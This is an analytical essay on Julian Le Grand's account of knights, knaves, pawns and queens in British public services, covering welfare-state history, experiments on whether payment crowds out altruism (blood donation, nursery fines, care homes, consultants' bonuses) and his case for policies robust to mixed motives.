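# Julian Le Grand on designing public services for knights, knaves, pawns and queens

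## The British welfare state and the questions Le Grand asked

Julian Le Grand is a British economist known for sorting the people involved in public services into knights, knaves, pawns and queens. Knights and knaves are providers, such as doctors, teachers, hospitals and schools. A knight wants to help others, while a knave pursues private interest. Pawns and queens are users, such as patients, pupils and parents. A pawn takes what is given, while a queen chooses. Le Grand argued that whoever designs a public service assumes, usually without saying so, which of these people will work in it and use it, and that the service is likely to fail if the assumption is wrong.

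In *Motivation, Agency, and Public Policy*, Le Grand (2003) asked a question about motive and another about power. The first was whether governments can rely on the altruism of professionals to produce good health care and education. The second was whether patients, parents and pupils should act as grateful recipients or as active consumers. Leigh (2004), in a review also titled *Motivation, Agency and Public Policy*, phrased the first as a question about government employees. This is a little narrow, since many of the hospitals, schools and care homes in Le Grand's examples are independent of the state, and he also asked about the motives of taxpayers.

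Le Grand took a doctorate in economics at the University of Pennsylvania, taught at Sussex, the London School of Economics (LSE) and Bristol, and returned to LSE as a professor in 1993. He was senior policy adviser to Prime Minister Tony Blair from 2003 to 2005, according to both LSE's *Summary Curriculum Vitae* (2022) and the British Academy, Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences. He also sat on the boards of several health authorities and was vice-chair of a hospital trust in the late 1990s. The CV describes him as one of the principal architects of Britain's public service reforms, so he had a stake in the policies he later assessed. But he had set out the core of his argument in 1995, before he worked in Downing Street, when a Conservative government was in office and its reforms of health and schooling were only a few years old.

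### A welfare state for pawns

After 1945 British governments built a system of social insurance, free health care, free secondary schooling and subsidised public housing. The state paid for most of these services through taxes and also ran them, owning the hospitals and employing the staff. In *Knights, Knaves or Pawns?*, Le Grand (1997) tried to work out what the system's founders believed about human behaviour. He followed the historian Rodney Lowe, who had divided them into "reluctant collectivists" such as William Beveridge and John Maynard Keynes, and democratic socialists such as the sociologist T. H. Marshall, the Labour politician Anthony Crosland and Richard Titmuss, the dominant figure in British social policy after the war. Lowe thought the democratic socialists did more to shape what the welfare state became, and Le Grand focused on their assumptions.

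The democratic socialists trusted the people who ran the system. They expected politicians and civil servants to identify needs accurately and meet them as well as the money allowed, and doctors and teachers to follow their professional ethic and think only of the people they served. They trusted individual professionals more than their trade bodies. Le Grand quotes Enoch Powell, a former health minister, complaining that the medical profession only ever wanted to discuss money with him. Yet the founding bargain of the National Health Service (NHS), the tax-funded health system, left each doctor free to use public resources as he or she judged best. The democratic socialists also expected better-off taxpayers to accept rising, redistributive taxes out of sympathy or civic duty.

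They expected much less of users. Patients were expected to "live up to their appellation and be patient", as Le Grand put it. They queued at the family doctor's surgery and waited their turn for hospital, where they put up with a public ward, bad food and doctors too busy or too self-important to explain the treatment. Parents were expected to trust that teachers knew best. One historian called the years from 1944 to 1975 the golden age of teacher control. After the comprehensive reforms of the mid-1960s, which moved away from selecting children for different schools by ability, parents were also expected to accept as much uniformity as equality required.

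Council tenants, who rented from local government, were expected to be grateful for their homes. Crosland himself complained in 1971 that the council decided which pets a tenant could keep and what colour to paint the doors, and the tenant had no right of appeal. Le Grand also retells a story in which the proprietor of the *Architectural Review* replied "But we KNOW what should be done!" when an assistant editor there suggested finding out what kind of housing people wanted.

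Le Grand summarised the system as "financed and operated by knights, for the benefit of pawns". Planners rarely write down their assumptions about human nature, and he conceded that some of his claims stood "more at the level of assertion than of scientifically established fact". The illustrations are good evidence of how services treated people but weaker evidence of what the founders believed. A waiting list, for example, may result from a shortage of surgeons as easily as from assumptions about patients.

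By the 1980s these assumptions were under attack. Many people, particularly in the middle classes, wanted something better than a standard service and bought private schooling and health insurance, and owner-occupation became by far the most popular form of housing. Le Grand's own research had found in 1982 that the middle classes benefited from key services at least as much as the poor did. Economists and political scientists of the public choice school argued that the behaviour of officials and professionals was easier to explain if they were assumed to be largely self-interested. Other scholars applied the same assumption to taxpayers, and traced the postwar growth of welfare states to what the middle classes stood to gain from them. The American writer Charles Murray argued in *Losing Ground* (1984) that people on benefits respond to incentives like anyone else, and by the mid-1990s the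 Labour politician Frank Field was building welfare proposals on self-interest.

Much of this work showed that self-interest could account for what people did. It did not rule out other motives, and Le Grand did not think it had. He argued that policy-makers had changed their minds, and that their new belief rested on no better evidence than the old one.

### Harnessing knaves and coercing them

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume had already given the new belief a famous slogan when he advised that in designing a constitution "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no aim but private interest. Hume thought government could use such people's greed and ambition to make them serve the public good.

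Le Grand saw Hume's advice at work in the quasi-market, the main device of the British reforms of the late 1980s and early 1990s. In a quasi-market the state pays for a service and independent providers compete to supply it. The provider is chosen either by the user, who holds a voucher or something equivalent, or by an agent who buys on the user's behalf. Parents could apply to the state school they preferred, and a formula tied each school's budget to the number of pupils it attracted. In the NHS of the 1990s the buyers were mostly agents, either health commissions or "fund-holders", family doctors who held a budget to buy treatment for their patients. Hospital trusts competed for these contracts. In social care, local government managers bought places in private and charitable homes. A quasi-market therefore does not by itself make users queens, since a patient whose doctor chooses the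 provider may have no more say than before.

A quasi-market combines public funding with competition between providers. Under a state monopoly, government both pays for the service and runs it, and a user who dislikes the local hospital must pay to go elsewhere. In an ordinary market, competing firms supply the service, but buyers spend their own money, so the rich can get more of it than the poor. A quasi-market differs from an ordinary market, according to a review of the 2003 book for Progressive Britain, a Labour-aligned organisation, in that people's purchasing power depends on their needs. The reformers hoped that competition would make providers efficient and responsive while public money kept access fair.

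Competition is supposed to work by appealing to knaves' self-interest. If a hospital loses contracts, its managers and doctors lose income and perhaps their jobs, so they attend to what purchasers want and waste less. A school that displeases parents loses pupils and the money that comes with them. In this account, services can improve even if nobody providing them cares about patients or children, which is Adam Smith's argument for ordinary markets applied to services that the state pays for.

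Le Grand found the same view of human nature in a second development, which he called "legal welfare". Government usually helps the poor by fiscal means, taxing some people and paying benefits to others after the market has distributed incomes. Under legal welfare, it intervenes earlier by requiring particular people to pay. A minimum wage makes employers pay low-paid workers more. The Child Support Agency, a British public body, pursued absent fathers for maintenance, whereas the older approach had treated the children of single mothers as a shared responsibility. Le Grand also included limits on working hours and the continental European duty on adults to support their elderly parents, which Singapore was then considering enforcing by law.

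This description of Britain in the mid-1990s was partly a forecast. The country had no national minimum wage yet, and the government had recently abolished the wages councils that set minimum pay in some trades. Le Grand treated their abolition as an exception to the trend. Quasi-markets also differ from legal welfare in that they give self-interested people a reason to do what the public wants, whereas legal welfare compels them, on the assumption that they will dodge their duties. Le Grand nevertheless took both policies as signs of a loss of faith in human benevolence. He wrote, admitting some caricature, that policies financed and staffed by knights and used by pawns had given way to ones "financed, staffed and used by knaves".

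### From the lecture to the later books

The 1997 article began as Le Grand's inaugural lecture at LSE, "New Visions of Welfare", which he gave on 12 July 1995. At the time he held a chair named after Titmuss, whose assumptions he was questioning. The lecture has knights, knaves and pawns, but no queens. Pawns are passive, unlike knights and knaves, who respond to the situation they are in. A patient who stops being a pawn can therefore only become a knight or a knave, which is why the reformed welfare state has knaves even among its users. The article ends by calling for "robust" policies that do not depend on any simple view of what motivates people.

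Le Grand's 2003 book, revised for a paperback edition in 2006, separated motive from power. It put users on their own scale, from pawn to queen, so that a doctor's motives and a patient's power could be considered separately. Le Grand argued that policy should not assume that providers are all knights or all knaves. Nor should it treat users as pawns, though they cannot be queens with unlimited choice over services and public money. The book applied these ideas to health care, schooling, social security and taxation, and proposed reforms such as matching grants for pensions. The reviewer for Progressive Britain took the aim to be a system that helps staff become knights and users become queens. Helping staff become knights fits poorly with the 1997 article, which preferred policies meant to work without changing anyone's motives.

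Le Grand examined how public services are delivered in two later works. Le Grand (2007), in *Introduction to The Other Invisible Hand*, began with the complaint that governments spend huge sums on services that are often poor, inefficient, unresponsive and unfairly distributed. His answer is in the book's subtitle, *Delivering Public Services through Choice and Competition*. Le Grand (2010), in *Knights and knaves return*, sorted the ways of running a public service into trust, mistrust, voice and choice, and examined the assumptions about staff motives behind each. He used examples from his years advising Blair.

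### Was the history right?

By then the chess pieces had become a standard way to describe the history of the British welfare state, and John Welshman (2007), in *Knights, Knaves, Pawns, and Queens*, complained that hardly anyone had tested this account. He tested it against the 1970s debate over "transmitted deprivation", the idea that poor parents pass poverty on to their children partly through the way they live. From that debate he drew three objections. He argued first that worries about how poor people behaved went well beyond benefit fraud, and second that the pawn does not capture how officials and experts saw the poor and the users of services. Third, he argued that Le Grand's dates are wrong, because Le Grand has policy-makers seeing users as passive until the mid-1980s, but users' conduct was already being debated in the 1970s.

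*The Unknown Titmuss* (Welshman, 2004) traces Titmuss's thinking from the 1940s to the 1960s. Le Grand and others had cast him as the great believer in passive welfare recipients. Titmuss had joined the Eugenics Society in 1937, and his first book, published the next year, warned of a "social problem group" that produced criminals and paupers. In 1944 he became a statistical adviser to the town of Luton, where a survey of 167 "problem families" attributed their troubles to causes including low intelligence, alcoholism and bad influences in childhood. It recommended health visitors, nursery schools and caseworkers. He then joined a national committee on such families, objected that it paid too little attention to prevention and rehabilitation, and resigned in 1950. In Welshman's reading, Titmuss did think about behaviour and wanted others to see the circumstances that shaped it.

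Le Grand had already conceded part of this. In the 1997 article he called social security "perhaps a partial exception", because its whole history is full of checks on people whom officials suspected of being workshy, and he described a constant tension there between seeing claimants as pawns and seeing them as knaves. This does not fully answer Welshman's first objection, because health visitors and caseworkers belonged to the health and social services, where Le Grand thought users were treated as pawns. However, the Luton survey found relatively few problem families, and Le Grand's picture of how a hospital treated an ordinary patient in 1965 holds up fairly well, because experts' views of problem families in the 1940s are weak evidence against it.

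Part of the quarrel is over the word "agency", which Welshman defines as the capacity to act, noting that in Titmuss's time the idea easily turned into the claim that bad conduct causes poverty. Le Grand's second question is about users' power over the service. A mother whose caseworker blamed her for her troubles was an agent in Welshman's sense, but she had no more choice of caseworker than a patient had of surgeon. The word "pawn" suggests both a lack of choice and passivity, but only the first applied to her.

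Le Grand's dates are harder to defend, and they matter most to his explanation of why policy changed when it did. If suspicion of users' behaviour ran through the whole period, a sudden loss of faith in the 1980s cannot fully explain the move to quasi-markets. His advice to policy-makers rests instead on the claim that nobody knows reliably what motivates doctors, teachers or taxpayers, and that could be true whatever Titmuss believed about the families of Luton.

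## Knights, knaves and how payment can change them

People who disagree about whether doctors are knights often disagree about what "knight" means. Le Grand defined "knight" and "knave" in his 2003 book, and Exworthy, Hyde and McDonald-Kuhne quote the definitions in *Knights and knaves in the English medical profession* (2016). He defined motivation as "the internal desires or preferences that incite action". A knight must want to help others "for no private reward". A knave helps others only when doing so serves the knave's own interests.

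Knights and knaves are defined by their motives, so they can behave in the same way. A surgeon who takes great care because good results attract private patients is a knave, even though her patients do well. Her motive shows only when her interests conflict with theirs, for instance when a patient would be better off without the operation. Mathias Risse, a philosopher who reviewed the book, noted that "knave" does not imply law-breaking, and that a knight will help others even against his or her own interests.

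Le Grand meant the words as labels for motives, "not necessarily individuals themselves", so one person can be both. Exworthy and colleagues cite the health policy scholar Rudolf Klein, who suggested that doctors may act as knights towards their patients and as knaves towards the state that pays them. Le Grand thought that Bernard Mandeville had used "knave" in this way before Hume did. In 1731, Mandeville described the ideal constitution as one that "remains unshaken though most men should prove knaves". Le Grand also worried that knights and knaves suggest a world made up entirely of men, and added that the balance of motives may well differ between men and women. One of the experiments on blood donors supports this.

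### Enjoyment, esteem and profit

A doctor who enjoys helping is hard to classify under these definitions. If her enjoyment counts as a private reward, she is a knave, and hardly any knights are left. Le Grand counted her as a knight, but it matters what she enjoys. Corduneanu, Dudau and Kominis (2020), in *Crowding-in or crowding-out*, separate enjoyment of a task, which benefits the person doing it, from the wish to do good to particular people or to society. A surgeon who loves difficult operations for their own sake has the first motive and might operate when waiting would be wiser, a temptation that a surgeon who takes pleasure in her patients' recovery doesn't face.

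A teacher who works hard to win the esteem of parents and colleagues is a knave in that respect. Exworthy and colleagues list status, power, income and freedom from outside control among the things a self-interested professional may want. The wish for esteem does little harm where others can recognise good teaching, but it gives the teacher no reason to help a quiet child whose progress nobody will notice.

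Economists have a way to write these motives down separately. Georgellis, Iossa and Tabvuma, in *Crowding Out Intrinsic Motivation in the Public Sector*, borrow a model from Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole in which a person's satisfaction with a job is

(v − c)a + xy + r.

Here *a* is the amount of helping the job involves, *v* is how much the person values each unit of helping and *c* is what she gives up to provide each unit. Pay and other outside rewards are *y*, and *x* is how much she cares about them. The last term, *r*, is what she gains from others believing she is altruistic. A knight has a high *v*. A teacher who works for esteem may have a *v* of zero and still work hard for the sake of *r*. Higher pay can reduce *r*, because onlookers can no longer tell whether she came for the children or for the salary. So people who help less once they are offered money may be just as altruistic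 as before but protecting their reputations.

Taking a profit does not by itself make the owner of a care home a knave. Suppose her residents would sleep better with a second nurse on duty at night, but no inspector or relative would ever notice the difference. If she hires the nurse and accepts a smaller profit, at least one of her motives is knightly. The manager of a charitable home who leaves the post empty and spends the money on a grander office shows no such motive.

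These cases lead to a more general objection. Le Grand understood self-interest broadly, as covering whatever people may care about. But a knight cares about other people, so a knight who helps them is also getting what she wants, and by this definition everyone is a knave. Risse replied that actions can still be more or less focused on oneself. One nurse stays late with a dying patient to comfort him, and another stays late for the overtime. Both do what they want, but the first wants something for the patient. This reply keeps the distinction between knights and knaves but makes it a matter of degree. That is only a small problem for Le Grand, since he was labelling motives, but it means that hospital staff can't simply be counted as one or the other.

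### Doing good and seeing it done

Le Grand distinguished two kinds of knight. An act-irrelevant knight who wants to help the hungry cares only that they are fed, no matter who feeds them. An act-relevant knight is also glad to see them fed, but gains further satisfaction from doing some of the feeding personally.

Act-irrelevant and act-relevant knights should behave differently when the state steps in. Suppose a woman gives £20 a month to a charity that takes meals to housebound neighbours, and the council then starts giving it an extra £20 a month. If she is an act-irrelevant knight who thought the old total was about right, she will stop giving, because the neighbours now eat as well as before without her money. If she is an act-relevant knight, she will carry on, because the council's £20 doesn't replace her own gift.

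The test is less clear-cut in practice. The council may raise her taxes to pay for its grant, which leaves her with less to give whatever her motive. Someone who gives to look generous will also keep giving after the council steps in, so continued giving is not enough to identify an act-relevant knight, though anonymous gifts would be better evidence.

The distinction matters most for public services when somebody has to do the work. In a hospital staffed by act-irrelevant knights, every doctor wants the night shift covered but would be just as happy for a colleague to do it. Act-relevant knights will volunteer, though they may hold on to patients whom a colleague could treat better. They also care about the terms on which they help, including payment.

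### Mixed motives in care homes and hospitals

Researchers have looked for knights and knaves among people who run and staff British services. Kendall (2001), in *Of knights, knaves and merchants*, studied the motives that fifty providers of residential care for older people in England expressed in 1997. He used cluster analysis, which groups respondents with similar answers, and found three groups, which he called empathizers, professionals and income prioritizers. All three combined knightly and knavish motives, in different proportions.

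Kendall also found a motive that Le Grand's scheme does not bring out, which he called "mercantile". Providers needed to feel that the home was theirs and that they controlled it. By Le Grand's definitions this is a private interest and so knavish, but it does not respond to money as greed does. An owner who wants to run her home her own way might give up a well-paid council contract that dictated her menus and staffing, and people designing policy for either knights or profit-seekers would not expect this. Kendall supported Le Grand's call for policies that do not depend on one view of motives, but he warned that policies that did not allow for this wish for control were likely to go wrong.

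Le Grand (2011), in *Quasi-Market versus State Provision of Public Services*, used the same research to argue against the idea that altruists work for the state and charities while self-interested people work for firms. On his reading, for-profit and non-profit operators differed little, and both most often said that they wanted to meet the needs of elderly people and felt a duty to society. Few people would tell an interviewer that they look after the old for the money, and Le Grand had warned in 2003 of a "halo effect", by which people profess the motives expected of them. Some of Kendall's providers did put income first, so the effect did not hide all self-interest. Still, the providers' answers are better evidence that motives were mixed than of how strong each motive was.

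A later study, *Changes over time*, examined whether the market had turned knights into knaves. English care homes faced more competition and heavier regulation between 1994 and 2003, and critics feared that their owners and managers would become more self-interested. The researchers used interviews and postal questionnaires in eight local authorities. Local markets changed a good deal, but the motives of individual owners and managers seem to have held fairly steady. However, knights who found the new market intolerable could have sold up before they were surveyed, so stable answers among those who remained do not rule out the possibility that the market drove some knights away.

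Hospital specialists, known in Britain as consultants, offer a different kind of evidence, because many have long received bonuses. The scheme dates from 1948, when the health minister needed specialists to join the new NHS and said he had to "stuff their mouths with gold". Under its later name, clinical excellence awards, it paid between £3,000 and £75,000 a year for work "over and above" a consultant's contract, in areas such as research, teaching and improving a service. The awards counted towards pensions, and committees on which doctors held at least half the seats decided who got them.

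By 2013, 61 per cent of the 40,000 consultants held an award, and the awards cost more than £500 million a year. Shared equally among all consultants, that would have been £12,848 each, or 11.8 per cent of salary. Performance pay in the public sector is usually worth no more than 5 per cent. Committees reviewed each award every five years and rarely withdrew one.

Exworthy and colleagues studied what the profession said when the scheme came under threat. A pay review body consulted on the scheme's future in 2010 and received 78 submissions from organisations and 42 from individuals. The researchers concentrated on the 53 from medical bodies and analysed how each one justified the awards. Almost all the medical bodies wanted to keep them. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, wrote that no consultant starts a project "solely because of the potential to receive an award", and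 that it was hard to see how consultants would be willing or able to continue some of their extra work without such a scheme. The Royal College of Physicians described an award as a source of pride and as compensation for turning down private practice.

The researchers thought the profession was using its claim to be knightly in a knavish way, since it warned that its altruism might not survive the loss of the money. They saw no sign in the submissions that the awards had weakened, or "crowded out", doctors' altruism. They suggested that the awards may even have strengthened it, because doctors controlled the criteria and felt that the scheme was their own.

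That suggestion goes further than the submissions can support. The documents came from the leaders of a profession defending its members' income, and a union was unlikely to say that bonuses had made its members greedier. Most of the individuals who wrote in seem to have held awards already. Exworthy and colleagues acknowledged that submissions are weak evidence of what motivates individual doctors, and they knew of no study that had measured how the awards affected doctors' behaviour. The scheme was as old as the NHS, so there was also no earlier period for comparison.

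### When a gift becomes a sale

Le Grand held that motives can change. In his theory, an act-relevant knight's satisfaction depends partly on what she gives up, so the size of a payment can change her reason for acting. A small payment recognises her sacrifice and leaves most of it in place, as a thank-you present does. With a larger payment, she is selling her help rather than making a sacrifice, so she loses the satisfaction and stops helping if the money does not cover her costs. If the payment is larger still, she helps again, but now as a job done for the going rate.

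In an invented example, a helper values the time and trouble a task takes at £100 and the satisfaction it brings her at £80. She loses all of that satisfaction if the payment exceeds £40. She accepts the task if the payment plus any satisfaction is worth at least £100 to her. A knave values the time and trouble at £100 too, but gets no satisfaction from helping.

| Payment | Helper's satisfaction | Helper's net gain | Helper's choice | Knave's net gain | Knave's choice |
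|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £80 | −£20 | refuses | −£100 | refuses |
| £30 | £80 | £10 | accepts | −£70 | refuses |
| £60 | £0 | −£40 | refuses | −£40 | refuses |
| £110 | £0 | £10 | accepts | £10 | accepts |

The helper accepts any payment from £20 to £40, refuses anything above £40 and below £100, and accepts £100 or more. The knave accepts only £100 or more. Above £40, nobody could tell the two apart by their choices.

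This helper would not do the task for nothing, so she is unlike people who already give blood. Suppose a second helper is identical except that the task costs her only £70. She helps without payment, because her £80 of satisfaction outweighs the cost. She also helps for £30, but an offer of £60 makes her stop, even though she had been working for free. At £70 she helps again.

The example also shows how easily experiments on payment could give conflicting results, even if they all studied the first helper. A researcher who compared no payment with £30 would see her start to help and conclude that payment works. One who compared £30 with £60 would conclude that payment discourages helping, and one who compared no payment with £60 would conclude that it makes no difference.

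This example depends on the sudden loss of satisfaction at £40. Suppose satisfaction fell gradually instead, by 50p for each pound of payment. The first helper would then refuse anything below £40 and accept anything from £40 upwards, even though her satisfaction kept falling. Payment can therefore weaken a motive without reducing supply. Supply falls only if, over some range, satisfaction drops faster than the payment rises. Jacobsen (2012), in *Management interventions and motivation crowding effects in public service provision*, makes the same point about staff. An incentive has a direct effect, because people like money, and a crowding effect. Performance suffers only when the crowding effect is negative and larger than the direct effect.

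Le Grand's theory ties the crowding effect to how much of the sacrifice a payment covers. Jacobsen uses a theory associated with the economist Bruno Frey, in which the effect depends on how people perceive a reward or a rule. Staff motivation weakens if they see it as an attempt to control them and grows if they see it as support (researchers call this growth "crowding in"). The two theories can predict different effects for the same payment. Under Frey's theory, a large bonus that staff regard as a tribute should not weaken their motivation, but a trivial one that comes with a monitoring form could weaken it considerably.

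A payment may also change how people see their own past conduct. Le Grand, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, imagined a dedicated doctor whose pay rises sharply when her hospital introduces performance pay. She may start to wonder whether she had been accepting too little for years, and may then keep asking what she stands to gain from her work. *What is Wrong with a Social Preference, or Two?* draws on psychological research to describe the opposite case, in which a person who does something for no obvious outside reason tends to conclude that she must care about it, and comes to care about it more.

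### Titmuss and the market for blood

Titmuss had made the best-known argument that payment can destroy altruism. In 1968 the health economists Michael Cooper and Anthony Culyer proposed supplementing Britain's voluntary blood donation system with a market in which some donors would be paid. Titmuss replied in *The Gift Relationship*, arguing that people need to help one another and that denying them the chance takes away a kind of freedom.

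He also made two predictions, which Le Grand restated in 2011. The first was that payment would reduce the quantity of blood, because existing donors would feel that money had devalued their gift and would stop giving. The second was that payment would reduce its quality. A donor who wants to help the recipient has every reason to mention an infection, whereas someone selling blood has a reason to hide it. Only the prediction about quantity depends on crowding out. Payment could lower quality without changing anybody's motives, by attracting new people who need the money. A better test for infection would weaken the argument about quality but not the one about quantity.

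Titmuss had no experiment to show that paying donors would discourage them. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, ran an experiment in a different setting, using fines instead of payments. For twenty weeks, they counted the parents who collected their children late from ten nurseries in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the nurseries began to fine parents who were at least ten minutes late 10 shekels, then less than three dollars. Late arrivals at those nurseries roughly doubled, and they remained high after the nurseries dropped the fine in the seventeenth week.

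Parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting apparently came to see lateness as something they could buy. This resembles Le Grand's change from a sacrifice to a sale, and the continued lateness after the fine ended suggests that a motive may not return when the payment is removed. But the parents were users of the service, and they may have been punctual out of guilt or good manners rather than altruism. They may also have learned from such a small fine that being late had no serious consequences, in which case their motives need not have changed.

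A second paper by Gneezy and Rustichini, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), is closer to Le Grand's theory because it varied the size of a payment for a good deed. Israeli school students collected for charity door to door. All of them heard a talk about the importance of the work, and some were also promised a payment, from the researchers' funds, of either 1 or 10 per cent of what they raised. The unpaid students collected an average of about 239 shekels, those on 1 per cent about 154, and those on 10 per cent about 219.

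Le Grand's theory predicts a fall followed by a recovery for larger payments, but here the fall came at the smallest payment, which on his account should have recognised the students' sacrifice. Perhaps the students saw one per cent of a collection more as an insultingly low wage than as recognition. If so, the size of a payment does not by itself determine how people perceive it, and Frey's emphasis on perception fits the result better.

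In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) tested Titmuss's argument about paying for blood. They invited 262 Swedish students to take the health examination that people must pass before they can become donors. They offered one group no payment, another 50 kronor (about seven dollars), and a third the choice of keeping the 50 kronor or giving it to charity. Among women, 52 per cent agreed without payment, 30 per cent agreed when offered payment, and 53 per cent agreed when they could give the money to charity. Among men, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

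The result for women matches what Titmuss predicted about quantity, and the charity option suggests why. It offered the same sum, but a woman who took part could show herself and others that she had not done it for the money. Concern for reputation would explain this just as well as Le Grand's idea of a sale. The contrast with the men supports his suspicion that motives may differ between the sexes, but with 262 people split by sex and into three groups, each comparison rests on a few dozen students. They were also agreeing only to an examination that comes before giving blood.

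Larger trials with real donations found the opposite. Lorenz Goette and Alois Stutzer's *Blood donations and incentives* (2020) reported a Swiss experiment with more than 10,000 previous donors. Offering a lottery ticket increased donations, especially among people who had given less often. Offering a free cholesterol test had no clear effect on the supply of usable blood. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim's *Will There Be Blood?* (2012) combined records from nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives with an experiment that offered donors gift cards. Rewards brought in more donors, and more valuable rewards brought in more still. The share of people turned away as ineligible did not rise, which counts against Titmuss's claim that payment lowers the quality of blood.

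The American gains were smaller than they first appeared, because a good part of the extra blood came from donors who would otherwise have gone to a neighbouring drive that offered no reward. Even so, there was no sign of the collapse Titmuss feared. Neither trial offered cash, which donors may see as a purchase, whereas a gift card or a lottery ticket from the Red Cross may seem like a thank-you present. Neither trial set up the kind of permanent market in blood that Titmuss was attacking, either. The trials show that a blood service can reward its donors modestly without driving them away, but they did not test whether it could pay them a market price.

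### Payment and the staff of public services

Blood donors give up an hour or so a few times a year, whereas doctors and teachers already receive a salary. The question for doctors and teachers is whether more pay, or pay tied to results, weakens an altruistic motive that has coexisted with their wages.

Georgellis and colleagues used the British Household Panel Survey, which interviews the same people year after year, to estimate what makes someone move from the private to the public sector. People were more likely to move if the researchers predicted that they would find the work itself more satisfying there. Better pay and conditions did not have that effect. In the NHS and higher education, higher predicted rewards made people less likely to move, which Georgellis and colleagues took as evidence that money deters applicants who care about the work. They did not find this effect in the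 rest of the public sector.

Even where the effect appears, it is a change in who takes the job. If a hospital raises its pay and attracts more knaves, its staff become less altruistic on average, although no knight has become a knave. Satisfaction with the work itself is also an imprecise measure of altruism, because a surgeon who simply loves operating would feel it too.

Corduneanu and colleagues collected studies of existing staff with conflicting results. Among doctors in China, heavy use of performance bonuses was associated with weaker motivation and poorer care. In an experiment in Germany, doctors provided more services when they earned a fee for each one, and patients with great medical needs benefited. American federal employees who expected merit pay received better performance ratings, and the link was no weaker among those who most wanted to serve the public. Corduneanu and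 colleagues could not explain the conflict by country, sector or research method, because each had produced both kinds of result. They concluded that researchers should look at how individual employees experience a reward.

The studies also measure different things, such as patients' outcomes, performance ratings and staff enthusiasm, and these can move in different directions. Jacobsen observed that most research on crowding out had looked at performance and that few studies had measured motivation directly. If performance falls after a hospital introduces a bonus, the staff may have become less motivated, or they may be neglecting work the bonus does not reward, as knaves would even if their motivation had not changed.

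Jacobsen drew on surveys of thousands of Danish teachers, physiotherapists, dentists and researchers. He studied rules and commands as well as pay, since managers in public services use these more often than bonuses. He found that how staff perceived such measures could substantially affect an organisation's performance. This could reconcile many of the conflicting results, but it also lets a researcher who already knows the outcome describe any failed bonus as controlling and any successful one as supportive. Testing the theory properly requires asking staff how they see the bonus before anyone knows whether it has worked.

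## The argument for robust policies, premise by premise

Le Grand set out his case for robust policies in a few pages of the 1997 article. He did not number his steps, but they amount to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody knows whether people in welfare settings will behave as knights or as knaves.
2. A knight strategy, which works only if providers are altruistic, fails badly if they are knaves.
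3. A knave strategy, which assumes that providers are self-interested, seems to do little harm if they are knights.
4. But a knave strategy may turn knights into knaves, and it is rarely watertight, so knaves will find ways round it.
5. Moral re-education is too vague a remedy for governments to rely on.
6. So governments should look for policies that work whichever motive providers have.

If knave strategies did knights little harm, it would be sensible to conclude, as Hume did, that governments should treat everyone as a knave. Le Grand avoided this conclusion by arguing that these strategies can change people and that people can cheat them. He also rejected the opposite approach of continuing to trust providers while trying to improve their characters. He arrived at robust policies by eliminating these options, but his argument is weaker because he left out at least two that other writers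 had already proposed.

### From ignorance to mixed motives

Le Grand noticed that people who argued about welfare reform rarely cited psychological research on motivation. He thought that such research might not exist or, more likely, that it had no simple interpretation. He also found few attempts to derive predictions from the rival assumptions and check them against what had happened. He concluded that, for the moment, "we do not know" how people will behave.

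In the article's abstract, Le Grand went further and wrote that policies made for knaves were "as likely to fail" as the older ones, since neither had any evidence behind them. But not knowing people's motives is no reason to think that both kinds of policy are equally likely to fail, and his own argument implies that one kind does more damage than the other when it fails.

By 2003 Le Grand no longer claimed that motives were unknown. He cited evidence that professionals in public services are neither all knights nor all knaves and that their motives are mixed. In 2010 he wrote of "the extent to which" professionals are one or the other, which treats the difference as a matter of degree.

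The change matters because it alters the reason for robust policies. In 1997, the doctors in a hospital might all be knights or all be knaves, and the government could not tell which, so it needed a policy it would not badly regret in either case. Better research could have removed that need. If psychologists had shown that nearly all doctors were knights, the government could simply have trusted them. Once the evidence points to mixed motives, further research of that kind does not remove the problem, because a policy has to cope with both sorts of doctor in one hospital and with both motives in one doctor. To that extent, the case for robust policies was stronger in 2003.

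In another way, the new premise weakens the argument for robust policies. A government that knows roughly how many knights and knaves it employs can estimate what trust and incentives would each achieve, and pick the better one. If no hospital is staffed entirely by knaves, the government doesn't need to protect itself against that case. It might reasonably trust the staff of one service and offer bonuses in another, and neither policy would have to be robust.

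The government still would not know how its policy will change people. The experiments on payment have produced conflicting results about this, and *‘Individual Failure’ and the Analytics of Social Policy* (2000) calls the difficulty "preference endogeneity", meaning that a policy can alter the wants of the people it is supposed to steer. This ignorance is enough to sustain Le Grand's argument, but the first premise then has to be about how people will respond to a policy, and evidence about their present motives cannot settle that.

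### The hospital and the golfers

Le Grand called it "reasonably self-evident" that a knight strategy will fail if most people are knaves. A hospital that pays salaries automatically and never checks anyone's work gives a lazy doctor no reason to turn up on time.

How badly the policy fails depends on what the knaves want, since a knave who wants esteem may work hard without a bonus or an inspector. Pettit allows for this by counting the wish for social acceptance as part of self-interest. Coates (1998) explains this in *The Theory of Institutional Design*, a review of the volume where Pettit's essay appeared.

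The political theorist Robert Goodin, who edited that volume, also thought that people's surroundings could bring out better motives. In *On Constitutional Design*, Goodin (1997) observed that jurors do try to put aside personal feelings, and that people who take an oath of office do try to resist private profit. The wording of a question can have a similar effect. People asked how much saving the Grand Canyon is worth answer in dollars, but they answer differently when asked whether they are the sort of people who would flood it for cheap electricity.

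Goodin was writing about constitutions, and a surgeon has to stay high-minded for thirty years rather than the few days required of a juror. Still, the danger in trusting people comes mainly from providers who want money or leisure and do not much care what anyone thinks of them.

It is less obvious that a knave strategy could work on knights, and Le Grand used the example of a hospital to show how. Most of its doctors are knights who do their best for their patients, often at considerable personal sacrifice. The hospital pays them fixed salaries and does not monitor or review their work. But a few consultants are knaves who spend their time on the golf course or looking after their investments. They neglect their patients so badly that the hospital's reputation suffers and its survival is in doubt.

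The hospital then brings in performance-related pay. The knights do not work for money, so they carry on as before and get the same satisfaction from helping patients. It now pays the golfers to do their jobs properly, and they start to perform at least as well as the knights. Everyone is working to the best of their ability, and the hospital is saved.

So if a government has to guess, it seems safer to assume that people are knaves. Knights will carry on regardless, but a hospital designed for knights may fail if the people in it turn out to be knaves.

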